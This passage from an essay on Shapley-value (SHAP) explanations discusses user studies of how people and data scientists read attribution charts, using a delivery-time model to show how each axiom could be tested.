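D'Eon and Larson's games are closer to model explanation, because most features have some effect on their own. But the story in these games may have encouraged equal splits. One participant remarked that players of such games usually share their loot evenly, whatever each contributed.

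Neither experiment used features as players, so the failure of the dummy axiom may not carry over to them. Someone may want to give an unproductive band member part of the fee out of kindness or for turning up, but those reasons don't apply to a feature such as the colour of a van. Lundberg and Lee's sickness score does use features, but neither symptom is a dummy. A direct test would give one group a story about people and another group the same numbers as effects on a prediction, then compare how much each group assigns to a player that adds nothing.

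### What people ask of an explanation

Even people who accept every axiom may want an explanation to do something other than divide a total. Kumar and colleagues argue this from research in the social sciences, citing a review in which Tim Miller found that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley attributions can answer such a question, but they compare the prediction with the base value, which may not correspond to any real case. For example, the delivery model can only estimate 10, 12, 14 or 22 minutes. If the base value is the model's average of 14.5 minutes, the attributions explain why a trip takes 22 minutes rather than 14.5, which a customer is unlikely to ask. Choosing a baseline that matches the customer's question avoids this problem.

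Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging marginal contributions. Each contribution measures what a feature adds in a different situation, but people select the comparisons that matter to them. In one example, beetles of a certain species grow long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if they have at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because long wings always require it but can develop with either mutation.

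The Shapley value captures this preference only in some cases. For a beetle with both mutations, compared with a baseline that has neither the mutations nor the right temperature, temperature receives 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. For a beetle with only one mutation, temperature and that mutation receive 1/2 each, because the baseline game does not account for the fact that the other mutation could have taken its place.

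People also want explanations to help them change an outcome or judge whether a model is acceptable. Attributions are of limited help in changing an outcome because they can differ from the effect of a small change to a feature. Kumar and colleagues worry that people judging a model will read their own expectations into the attributions. They cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson with a company's data science team, in which managers called a model useful because some of its highly weighted features matched their business intuition.

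A defender of efficiency can reply that a known total makes the attributions useful for accounting. A reader can check that the list is complete, and an analyst can group features without losing part of the prediction. They can also use the totals to compare cases. If the baseline is a dry, quiet trip, rain receives 7 minutes and rush hour 5 for a wet rush-hour trip. For a wet trip at a quiet time, they receive 4 and 0. The differences, 3 and 5, add up to the 8 minutes between the two estimates.

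The comparison can still mislead, because it attributes 3 of the extra 8 minutes to rain even though it rained on both trips and only the time of day changed. Using the wet, quiet trip as the baseline attributes all 8 minutes to rush hour. The sum is correct either way, so it does not show which comparison answers the question.

### How data scientists read SHAP charts

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how well data scientists, the people most likely to use SHAP, understood it. The study compared the SHAP software with charts from a generalized additive model (GAM), in which each feature has its own curve.

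Kaur and colleagues first watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP and six used a generalized additive model (GAM). The researchers had made sure the exercise included six common problems, such as missing ages replaced with the average. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six on average, and only three of the 11 noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

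A survey of 197 data scientists then randomly assigned each person to SHAP or the GAM, and to normal or scrambled charts. The scrambled charts rearranged the feature names so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared most important and those with the largest appeared least important.

| Outcome | SHAP compared with the GAM | Scrambled compared with normal charts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what the charts showed | Lower with SHAP | No significant difference |
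| Confidence in understanding the charts | Lower with SHAP | No significant difference |
| Mental effort | Higher with SHAP | No significant difference |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Higher with SHAP when both were scrambled | Lower with scrambled charts |
| Rating of the model as ready for use | No significant difference | No significant difference |

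People doubted the model more when the charts were scrambled, so they were paying some attention to the content. But few mentioned any suspicion, and about two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use. Roughly 100 people saw each kind of chart, which gave a standard test about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so the study could have missed smaller effects.

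The lower scores for SHAP are little evidence for or against the Shapley axioms. The GAM had no interactions, so the height of each curve relative to its average is also that feature's Shapley value under marginal expectations. Both groups therefore saw attributions that satisfied the axioms, but in different charts and for different models. The scrambled charts don't test any one axiom on its own either, because rearranging the names preserves the total but can give a large attribution to a feature the model ignores and unequal attributions to interchangeable features.

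### Confidence and better decisions

Every participant in Kaur and colleagues' survey received an explanation, so the study cannot show whether SHAP is better than no explanation. The survey measured accuracy by whether participants could read the charts, and it asked for their opinion on readiness for use. A study of decisions needs an outcome that researchers can mark as right or wrong, such as whether a user accepts correct predictions and rejects incorrect ones.

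According to Kumar and colleagues, a 2019 user study by Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. This result is more relevant to decisions than ratings of confidence or satisfaction, though it does not prove that SHAP never helps.

People can also understand a model better without making better use of it. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that used simple models. Participants who could see how a model with few features worked were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. Seeing how the model worked also made them worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. The experiment did not use SHAP, but it shows why a study needs to measure decisions separately from understanding.

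All these user studies date from 2020 or earlier, and most of their participants were data scientists or online workers. Finding out whether SHAP helps a doctor treating a patient or an analyst reviewing a loan make better decisions would require experiments with those people and tasks.

### Isolating one axiom

Most user studies compare whole displays that differ in charts, wording and amount of information as well as in the attribution rule. To isolate an axiom's effect, researchers would have to show everyone the same model, chart and instructions and change only the attribution values, so that one group sees values that satisfy the axiom and another sees values that break it.

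The delivery model provides suitable figures for a wet rush hour. Each alternative below breaks one axiom and keeps the other three.

| Rule behind the figures | Rain | Rush hour | Van colour | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 | 0 | None |
| Remove one feature at a time | 10 | 8 | 0 | Efficiency |
| Always add rain first | 4 | 8 | 0 | Symmetry |
| Split equally among all features | 4 | 4 | 4 | Dummy |
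| Split equally among features that contribute | 6 | 6 | 0 | Additivity |

The instructions must not say that the figures add up to the prediction, because that would be false for one group. Participants would also need to see several models, because no one can recognise a violation of additivity from one chart, and a rule that always adds rain first looks unfair only in a model where rain and rush hour are interchangeable.

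Another group should see the prediction without any attributions, to show whether the attributions help. Researchers could then ask participants questions whose answers they can check against the model, and record trust separately. Differences between groups would still need careful interpretation, because a rule that breaks an axiom also changes the size and ranking of the attributions. The uniqueness theorem rules out a control that uses a different rule but keeps every axiom. Researchers could instead compare rules that break different axioms but change the attributions by similar amounts.

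The result would depend strongly on the choice of questions. If participants have to say how much longer the trip takes than a dry, quiet one, the Shapley figures add up to the correct 12 minutes, while the figures from removing one feature at a time, which break efficiency, add up to 18. If participants have to say how much time the company would save by moving the delivery to a quiet hour, removing one feature at a time gives the correct answer of 8 minutes, while the Shapley value is 5.
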